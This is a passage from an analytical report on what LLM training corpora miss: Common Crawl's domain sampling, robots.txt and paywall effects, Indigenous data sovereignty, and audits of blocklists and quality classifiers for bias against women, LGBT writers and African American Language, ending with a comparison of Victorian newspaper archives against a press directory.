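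Scans that do reach the web seldom enter a corpus through a crawl. Libraries often publish scans as PDFs or images, but more than 99% of Common Crawl's successful downloads are HTML, the code of ordinary web pages (Thompson, 2024, *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*). Many HTML pages may also hold little prose. Visokay and colleagues recovered at least 500 characters of text from only 58% of 194.9 billion page captures (2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Much of the remainder is presumably menus and pictures, but a 50-word death notice would also fall short of 500 characters.

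### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Baack interviewed its director and main crawl engineer in 2023. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that the organisation denies having the entire web, or even a representative sample of it. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Baack's report for the Mozilla Foundation, the engineer calls the archive's share of the web "very, very small".

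Nobody can say what percentage of the web is missing from Common Crawl. Behrendt (2022) asked the project's mailing list *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, and the web researcher Henry Thompson replied that the web has no total size, because servers create many pages on request, depending on the visitor and the time of day.

The selection is a stratified sample, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*. The crawler treats each registered domain (such as example.org) as a separate group and takes a larger sample from domains with a higher rank. The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a domain by following links:

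*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*)

Here *d*(*u*, *v*) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *u* to domain *v*, and the sum runs over all other domains. If 20 sites link directly to a newspaper and 300 more are two links away, they contribute 20 + 300/2 = 170, and each more distant site adds less. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, spammers find harmonic centrality harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, Google's original measure. But an honest site that few others link to also gets a low rank, whatever it publishes.

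Common Crawl's sample of each domain is shallow. Its July 2022 crawl took 3.1 billion pages from 37 million domains, an average of 83 per domain, according to *ClueWeb22* (2022). The crawl was also limited to 150,000 addresses per host (a named part of a domain, such as news.example.org), so very large sites lose text as well. Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because its crawler obeys their restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

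Two studies from 2026 seem to give conflicting estimates of how much Common Crawl misses. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three researchers at the Common Crawl Foundation, compares successive crawls with one another. In its model, about 40% of domains form a stable core that every crawl visits, and the fitted coverage of a single crawl is about 78%. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) starts instead from an outside list, the Slovak registry's record of all 493,505 domains ending in .sk. Of 10,000 drawn at random, 7,787 answered a request, and only 2,010 of those appeared in Common Crawl's crawls of July to September 2026.

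About three quarters of the working Slovak sites were missing. Some will be placeholder pages with nothing to collect, though Lawenda could confirm this for only 40 domains in the sample. Both studies can be right, because the 78% is a share of the domains the crawler already draws on and excludes sites it never considers.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), also from the foundation, estimates how many good pages the crawler knew about but did not fetch. For each host, Ostendorff multiplied the number of unfetched addresses by the share of fetched pages that a quality filter had kept. The total for one crawl in early 2024 was 58 million pages, and news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts with missing pages. Hosts ending in .uk made up only 6.1% of hosts but had 23% of the missing pages. The estimate assumes that unfetched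 pages resemble fetched ones, and "good" means only that a page would pass a classifier.

Ostendorff proposes fetching about three pages from each host, scoring their quality, and crawling deeply where the scores are high. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as crawling every host to the same depth. It would also mean filtering for quality before collection, and Ostendorff warns that languages and regions the classifier scores poorly could lose coverage. Auditors can now rerun a filter on the pages it rejected because Common Crawl keeps them, but they could not do this for pages the crawler never fetched.

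### Paywalls, dead links and platforms

A paywall does not always keep text out of a corpus. Some publishers' servers send the full article only to subscribers, so a crawler gets a headline and perhaps a paragraph. Others send everyone the full article, along with code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the whole text, as *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes the magazine's estimate that the archives contain millions of articles from news organisations. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found paywalls on 24.6% of the largest domains in three training corpora, compared with 1.6% of a random sample. Publishers with paywalls had clearly contributed a lot of text, though not necessarily from behind the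 paywall.

Pages also disappear before a crawler arrives. Paris and colleagues tested their model on the German Academic Web, an archive of pages from academic sites, crawled twice a year between 2013 and 2019. They estimate that, outside a small permanent core, each crawl captured 51% of the pages within reach, and 62% of pages lasted from one crawl to the next. A new page therefore had a 49% chance of missing its first crawl and a 38% chance of vanishing before the second. Adding up every way in which a page could miss all the crawls of its life gives

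0.49 × 0.38 ÷ (1 − 0.49 × 0.62) ≈ 0.27

so roughly a quarter of these pages would have gone without a single capture. The model counts a page as gone if it merely drops out of the crawler's reach, so some of them may still be online.

Social platforms keep many posts behind a login. Video sites are open, but a text crawler gets little from them. In the thread that Behrendt started, Nagel recalled discussing whether to crawl YouTube at all, because a few hundred thousand pages were a "ridiculously small fraction" of the site and Common Crawl saved only the page around each video. If the cannery workers posted videos in their dialect, a crawl would keep little more than the titles.

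### Sites that refuse

Website owners can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists what each may not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys the file, and the main AI companies' crawlers generally do too. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, and publishers began using the file to block it.

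Longpre and colleagues, at the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked robots.txt restrictions on about 14,000 domains from the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of these were the domains that supplied the most tokens, and 10,000 were drawn at random from those that all three corpora share. They checked monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt, from January 2016 to April 2024, in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They counted a domain as restricted if it completely shut out at least one of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

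Domains that restricted crawling through robots.txt supplied about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%, and forums and social media sites also added restrictions. Terms of service, which most crawlers ignore, forbade crawling or AI use for about 45% of C4's tokens, compared with about 5% for robots.txt.

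These percentages measure how much of the text already in the corpora a developer could not collect again while obeying the files. They overstate the loss to any one crawler, because a site that blocks only OpenAI counts as restricted. In C4's largest domains, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, and sites that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%.

Later studies cover more of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) surveyed the million most visited websites in September 2025. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In October 2026, Lawenda collected opt-outs from 3.4 million sites that Common Crawl had listed in five countries.

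| Study | Sites | Share refusing | What counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Largest domains in three corpora | 26.5% | Full block on at least one listed crawler |
| | Random domains from the same corpora | 3.4% | Same |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Thousand most visited sites | 25.2% | Block on GPTBot |
| | Million most visited sites | 10.6% | Same |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | 60.0% | Full block on any of 63 AI crawlers |
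| | Misinformation sites with a robots.txt | 9.1% | Same |
| Lawenda | German sites | 0.70% | Any opt-out from AI training |
| | Czech sites | 3.82% | Same |

Definitions of refusal differ too much for a single trend line, but refusal is clearly concentrated among large sites and serious news publishers. In the reputable news group, the share of sites refusing AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. That growth may slow. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an earlier study of popular sites in which blocking surged and then grew more slowly.

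The *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block other crawlers. Their recent articles may therefore be missing from corpora built on Common Crawl but present in OpenAI's.

### Absence as a choice

Some gaps may be better left unfilled. Hegarty (2022), who studied national web archives, argued that "absence can reflect people expressing agency over the contexts in which they interact". People who posted on a small support forum in 2009, for instance, might be relieved that no crawler found it.

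The argument is strongest for Indigenous communities, because outside institutions often hold the recordings of their languages and stories. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people has authority over data about itself, its land and its culture. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are one statement of it. In *Memory Without Origin* (2026), Lo, who heads the University of Virginia's libraries, stresses that under these principles a community's rights over its records do not depend on who owns the tapes or the copyright. A university that holds an elder's oral history therefore cannot decide whether to allow AI training on it just by checking its own legal title.

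Lo points out that if a donor or community withdraws consent, an archive can close a file to readers or remove it from an index that an AI system searches, but cannot take it out of a trained model. Lo would therefore permit search systems that cite their sources but set a presumption against training. Lo also warns about companies that pay for scanning and keep copies. If the contract does not limit how they use those copies, the archive has agreed to AI training without discussing it. The archives least able to pay for scanning will find such offers hardest to turn down, so closing the digitisation gap quickly can mean giving up the right to refuse AI training.

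*Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026) is about a digital archive of Indigenous languages, and it groups AI scraping with older extractive ways of documenting languages. Khanna and Li, who want these languages to have a larger presence, also ask for datasets that the communities govern themselves.

The opposing concern is that when sites withdraw, the remaining corpus is skewed. Longpre and colleagues expected corpora to shift away from news and forums and towards company websites and online shops. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Among sites that US Democrats and Republicans shared about equally, 18.5% blocked it, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side.

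The skew in which sites block crawlers is well established, but its effect on corpora is less certain, and the damage so far looks modest. In FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this, and they report much larger increases in their discussion than in their results section without explaining the difference. They also looked for a fall in educational quality, as scored by a classifier, but found a small rise.

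Not everyone whose text remains in a corpus has agreed to its use. To opt out through robots.txt, a site owner has to know about the crawlers and name each one correctly. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but left its actual crawler unblocked. Lawenda found that when owners had to switch on an opt-out, it covered at most 2.1% of a provider's sites, compared with 60–95% when it was active by default. A community whose recordings are on a museum's website has no robots.txt of its own with which to block crawlers.

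An auditor still counts a refusal as an absence, because a model that has never seen a language cannot use it, whatever the reason. The auditor's recommendation does depend on the reason. Better crawling is a sensible response to neglect, but after a refusal the developer has to negotiate or do without the texts.

### Telling refusal from neglect

An auditor can start by comparing Common Crawl's index, which lists the addresses captured in each crawl, with old copies of a site's robots.txt, the file used to block crawlers. Suppose a town newspaper has put 6,000 articles online, the index lists 900 of them, and the newspaper's robots.txt has never blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Since the crawler captured some articles, Common Crawl probably neglected the other 5,100. If captures had stopped in the month a block appeared, the newspaper's refusal would be the more likely explanation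 for the gap.

A current robots.txt does not establish whether a site allowed crawling in the past, because many owners object only after a crawler has visited. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found CCBot named in 353,000 robots.txt files on sites that had already contributed to CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions made from Common Crawl. Older copies are not always available. The Wayback Machine has gaps, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found robots.txt files for only about 409,000 of the million sites they studied in a typical Common Crawl release.

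Common Crawl's index can also make a site look missing when it isn't. *The Atlantic* found that a search for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports the same problem for more than 1,000 other domains. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files without breaking their integrity. After a removal request, it hides the addresses from its public tools and leaves them out of later crawls. Text can therefore look absent while anyone can still download it, so an auditor has to check the archive files directly.

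A takedown record shows that someone asked for a page to be removed, but the page may still be there. Common Crawl's website has an "Opt-Out Ledger", but requests that publishers send privately to AI companies may not appear in any public record.

Some websites block crawlers without recording the block in a file such as robots.txt. Services such as Cloudflare, which carry traffic for many websites, can stop crawlers before they reach a site. Other sites return nothing to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites returned nothing to visitors using two crawler names associated with Anthropic, and only about half of those sites had matching rules in robots.txt. An auditor can test for such blocks today but usually cannot tell when they began.

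Other robots.txt files contain an opt-out that the site's owner did not choose. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, added an AI-training opt-out to its customers' files in August or September 2026. That default accounts for 78% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. A shopkeeper who has never seen the setting has neither refused nor agreed in any ordinary sense, and an auditor could tell that the opt-out came from Shoptet only by comparing the file with its template.

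Common Crawl's data undercount refusals because sites that block CCBot rarely get onto its lists. In the Slovak sample, 2.75% of working sites off the list blocked CCBot by name, compared with 0.35% of those on it, and Lawenda estimates that the list misses about a third of the country's opt-outs. Still, only about 160 of the 5,777 missing sites blocked CCBot by name. Some of the others may use blanket or invisible blocks, but unless those are very common, most of the sites are missing because Common Crawl did not select them.

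## Texts removed by filters

When archivists destroy a file after appraisal, at most a note of its contents survives. Filters leave much better evidence, because the pages they reject are usually still in Common Crawl. Anyone who has the filter can run it again, read the rejected pages and count whose writing is among them.

Auditors have difficulty obtaining the filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code for their filters. Several reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text. Auditors therefore mostly study the filters of open corpora or build replicas from published descriptions.

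### How filters decide

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that a page may not contain. The one Google used for C4 is usually known by the name of the company Shutterstock. The list's makers wanted to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm. For C4, Google removed every page that contained even one listed word. Another list, adapted from the slur database Hatebase, targets racist and misogynist language. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it on web text, its five most frequent matches included "married to".

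A quality classifier scores pages by their resemblance to a reference collection. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from a reference collection of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, without anyone marking pages as well or badly written. The classifier gave high scores to pages that used words and phrases more common in the reference collection.

Toxicity classifiers work in much the same way, except that people have labelled the training examples as abusive or harmless. Classifiers can differ widely in what they flag as abusive. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

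A developer using a language identifier chooses how probable the right language must be for a page to stay. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) discards documents with a probability below 0.5, whereas C4 required 0.99. An English page with two paragraphs of Polish might pass the first test and fail the second. Some cruder rules also select by language. One filter that Mohri and colleagues tested requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with". On its own, it removed about half of the text in their sample of Common Crawl.

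### Removal rates and their ratio

To find out whether a filter affects one group more than another, an auditor calculates a removal rate for each:

removal rate = the group's texts that the filter removes ÷ all the group's texts before filtering

The auditor then divides one removal rate by the other. Suppose the language check and the length rule remove 560 of the town newspaper's 900 crawled articles, or 62%, and 1,240 of 8,000 articles from a national daily, or 15.5%. The ratio is 62 ÷ 15.5 = 4, so the filters are four times as likely to remove an article from the town newspaper as one from the daily.

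Rates of 0.4% and 0.1% also have a ratio of 4, but at those rates the town newspaper would lose only three or four articles. An auditor therefore has to report the rates along with the ratio. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results show why. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, found the people named in them who have Wikipedia pages, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions that each one removed. These are the rates for Western men and women under five of the filters:

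| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 4.2 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 0.8 |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 0.7 |

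The filter with the highest ratio removes less than 1% of the mentions of women. The quality classifiers remove far more mentions, and a larger share of those of men than of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, and their figures support this for each such filter on its own. But a real pipeline applies several filters in turn. If a developer used The Pile's toxicity classifier and then the Reddit-based quality classifier, and the two acted independently, about 66% of the mentions of women and 55% of the mentions of men would remain. Someone who audited only the toxicity classifier would wrongly conclude that the pipeline removes a larger share of the mentions of women than of men.

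The test is clearly limited because people with Wikipedia pages are not typical of the people mentioned on web pages. Part of the gap also comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and many developers would consider it correct to remove those mentions.

### The blocklist in C4

In the best-known audit of a filter, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 and released it with and without the blocklist, so that anyone could see what the list had removed.

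The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of under 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist is more likely to remove long pages, whatever their subject.

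Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they tested, words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. They also read a small sample of removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some of these inoffensive pages discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages with either word were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but the list also kept a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people out of the data for models trained on C4.

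The most widely cited result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by the variety of English they most resembled, using a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data on the places where people posted them. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

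### African American Language in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 12 open corpora. They looked for what they call African American Language, a variety spoken by many, though not all, African Americans, with its own grammatical rules, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving". Using the same tweet-based classifier, they found it in between 0.007% of documents (in RedPajama) and 0.18% (in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2). Their baseline was FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered to keep only educational text. Its share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

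In their counts, 447,032 documents in C4 were classified as African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, which is close to the 42% reported in the 2021 audit. But the blocklist explains little of the variety's scarcity, because African American Language made up only about 11 documents in 10,000 without the blocklist, compared with about 8 with it.

Both audits depend on the classifier, which performs poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the texts it had selected from C4. The annotators found features of the variety in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The true share in C4 may therefore be less than half the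 published figure, unless the classifier also misses many genuine texts, which the annotators did not test. The false matches weaken the 42% removal rate too, because it covers everything the classifier selected, which will have included some lists of song titles containing a blocklisted word.

The text left in the filtered corpus is often a poor example of how people speak. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the variety were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier selected from filtered C4 shared sequences of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. The blocklist had lowered both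 figures. The stereotype figure means little, however, because the annotators agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 other filters on African American and White Mainstream English from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower average scores. This is weaker evidence than a removal rate, since a developer might set the cut-off below both averages. The African American texts were also about a third shorter, and some filters give higher scores to longer texts. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of natural conversation than to tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, and the small effect of the C4 blocklist is consistent with this.

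### Whose writing counts as good

Researchers have to test a quality classifier on texts whose authors they know something about because, unlike a blocklist, it has no readable list of what it rejects.

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica of GPT-3's filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because the genre stays the same while the writers' circumstances vary, and because a postcode links each school to census data. Each article's score was the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belonged with the reference texts.

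Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher, but the effects were modest. Where house prices were twice as high, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher. Schools in wholly rural counties scored about seven points below those in wholly urban ones. All the social factors together accounted for 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

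Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Since the main comparison between schools did not control for topic, some of the difference between rural and urban schools may come from what students wrote about rather than how they wrote.

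Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had indistinguishable scores. In essays for an English-language examination, the question that candidates answered predicted the score far better than the mark they received. Essays on advertising scored high and essays on group travel scored low. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. The classifier had learned to recognise the subjects and style of its reference texts, which is all it was trained to do. Gururangan and colleagues also caution against expecting a neutral standard from archivists, because archives have likewise favoured colonial voices over those of the colonised.

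A larger study confirms that the choice of reference texts strongly affects which pages a filter scores highly. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing the owner, and ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites. Classifiers that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia as their reference gave high scores to news sites. With Wikipedia itself as the reference, sites about research, film and music scored high. A replica of GPT-3's filter placed a third of home inspectors' pages in its lowest-scoring tenth.

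Lucy and colleagues found that a set of rules Google DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They had expected organisations, which can pay editors, to do better. The difference arose partly because companies publish many short, repetitive product pages. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. These results are evidence against the idea that filters always favour the powerful.

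Language identification produced a clearer disadvantage. All the pages in the study had already passed one English identifier. A second one, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, at a cut-off that removed about 5% of pages overall. Names of people, places and products sometimes made English text look foreign, and some pages repeated their content in Chinese or another language. A developer who wants only English text may accept losing the bilingual pages, but not the pages that contained only English.

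Classifiers can also favor incidental features of their reference texts, such as length. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier whose reference texts were short gave higher scores to shorter documents. GPT-3's filter, whose reference texts included whole books, favored longer ones. The 2025 paper also finds that the pages a classifier keeps need not resemble the reference texts, because the benefit comes from discarding the worst pages. An auditor who knows only that a developer used Wikipedia as a reference therefore can't deduce what the filtered corpus looks like.

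*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) derives multilingual classifiers from English ones and reports that they performed as well as classifiers built for the languages concerned, with no added bias towards English. But scores shifted for languages outside the training data. If a developer applied one cut-off to every language, that shift alone could remove much more text in some languages than in others.

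### The 2026 audit of four filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues reported much larger figures in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They split 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl into sentences, then ran the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists and two toxicity classifiers, HateBERT and the one used for Dolma, on them. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, 1.6 times the rate of 48.5% for sentences that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

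Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated these group rates on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The rates therefore do not mean that nearly half of all sentences about cisgender people contain an obscene word. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test on the same month's crawl, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the group, and the difference comes from the denominator.

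This choice can create a difference between groups that the blocklist treats alike. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B, and the blocklist flags 30 of each. The other filters flag 10 more sentences about A and 30 more about B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist's share of all sentences | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 1.0 |
| Blocklist's share of flagged sentences | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 1.5 |

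A ratio like the published 1.6 could therefore arise even if the blocklist flagged mentions of transgender and cisgender people equally often. For women, the earlier test provides independent support because it used all mentions and still produced a ratio of 1.8, but it did not cover transgender people separately.

The published rates do not quite fit the description either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences were not flagged. The denominator must have included unflagged sentences, and nobody can convert the percentages into removal rates without knowing what it was.

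The most extreme result is for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations' classification. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region, while the other three filters flagged 0.2%, 8.1% and 0.4%. If the sentences did come from the flagged set, their selection explains most of the 99.3%. The other three filters together can account for at most 8.7% of the sentences, so the Shutterstock list must have flagged at least 91.3%.

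Even so, these sentences were probably unusual. The audit also tested three guardrails, models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and two of them classified more than 95% of the same sentences as unsafe. The guardrails were not used to select the sentences, so the arithmetic does not explain their results. One possible explanation is a batch of near-identical adult advertisements that name a country in the region. Stranisci and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates, identify a cause, or report the number of sentences, so the figure does not support a claim about Central American writing in general.

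Rates measured on sentences also can't be read as rates for pages. C4's blocklist deleted whole pages, so a sentence with no listed word was removed if one appeared anywhere else on its page. If 2% of sentences contained a listed word at random, a page of 30 sentences would have a 45% chance of deletion. The list actually removed under 8% of C4's pages, because listed words cluster on certain pages.

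Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and say whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. The 88.5% is not the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The students' agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The audit is good evidence that these filters remove harmless sentences about marginalised people, but not of how often they do so.

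### The case for filtering

Developers have a strong practical reason to tolerate such mistakes. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than the 10³⁰ at which they expect unfiltered Common Crawl to outperform filtered data. They also found that large models can benefit from very bad text. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters improved when pages with their words in random order were added to its data. The rejected texts therefore have some value, but few developers yet have the computing power to train on all of them.

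That argument supports quality filters, but it gives little support to blocklists and toxicity filters, which are meant to keep a model from learning abuse and pornography. Quality filters can't replace them. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. A developer who wants less abusive text has to look for it directly and decide how many harmless pages to give up in the process.

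A developer may also want to remove accurate text because people could use it to cause harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests such filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. If a developer teaches such a model to refuse dangerous questions, a user can train the refusals away, but a model that never saw the material has to learn it from the beginning. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered in several stages, which together took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

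An announced removal is unusually easy for an auditor to interpret because the developer has said what kind of text is missing and why. But the auditor cannot tell from the announcement how accurately the filter worked. A classifier for biological-threat material may also reject ordinary pages about infectious disease, just as C4's blocklist rejected medical pages. A developer can hardly publish the most dangerous pages it found, but it could let a trusted outsider read a random sample of the rejected pages and report how many were harmless.

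## Comparing a corpus with an independent list of what existed

An auditor who reruns a filter can recover only texts that a crawler once fetched. To identify texts that were never fetched, the auditor needs a list of what existed, compiled independently of the corpus. Historians of the Victorian press have such a list because Charles Mitchell's firm catalogued British newspapers for advertisers. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compared Mitchell's list with a large digital archive. They call this method an environmental scan.

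### The environmental scan

The British Newspaper Archive is a commercial website with scans of newspapers from the British Library. The copy that Beelen and colleagues obtained in 2021 has about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920 and close to 150 billion words, roughly as much text as C4.

They began by turning Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, first published in 1846 and annual from 1856, into data. An entry usually gives a newspaper's title, town, price and declared politics. Standard text recognition software produced poor results on the old pages. *Digitising newspapers press directories to understand the landscape of historical newspapers*, by the research project Living with Machines, explains how the project retrained existing models on a few examples from the directories to find the columns and read the text more accurately. The project then split the text into separate entries.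 For the scan, the team used 53 editions that it had corrected by hand.

Next, the researchers tried to match each directory entry to a title in the archive. They found a match for the *Brackley Observer*, a Liberal paper priced at a penny-halfpenny, but not for the *Altrincham and Bowdon Guardian*, which took "no part in politics". The matching is imperfect, and some titles in the archive have no entry in the directories.

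Using these links, they found that about 20% of the titles once printed had been digitised by 2021. The share falls almost continuously from about 1860, because the number of newspapers grew faster than the number of digitised ones. It is also lower for London than for the provinces. These figures count titles rather than issues, because the directories do not record how many issues each newspaper printed. The town newspaper that lost its back issues in a flood would count as digitised for 1930 even if a third of that year's issues no longer existed.

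The last step was to find out how the missing papers skew the archive. Editors described their papers' politics in about 120 ways (the London *Morning Advertiser* used five in a few years). Beelen and colleagues reduced these to seven categories. For most of the period, Liberal papers' share of the archive is about 10 percentage points higher than their share of the directories. Conservative papers are also overrepresented, but by less. Neutral and Independent papers are underrepresented, generally by around five points.

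The political skew came from the order in which newspapers were scanned. The first large projects, between 2004 and 2009, served academic researchers, and the curators chose long-running, "serious" newspapers from different regions, which tended to support a party. About a third of the way through the sequence, the share of Neutral papers among new scans rose steeply as the emphasis moved to people researching local and family history. The skew shrank as the archive grew, but the early batches still circulate as separate datasets. *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) examines one of these, the JISC corpus. Two historians who say they searched "the digitised Victorian press" may therefore have searched collections with different politics.

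A shortage of non-party papers also changes the archive's mix of subjects. Beelen and colleagues looked for words that distinguished one group of papers from others published in the same year. "Miner" and "joiner" were typical of Liberal papers, "gentry" and "earl" of Conservative ones, and sporting terms of Neutral ones. Training data drawn from the early scans would therefore contain proportionally less about sport than the Victorian press published, although nobody had set out to exclude it.

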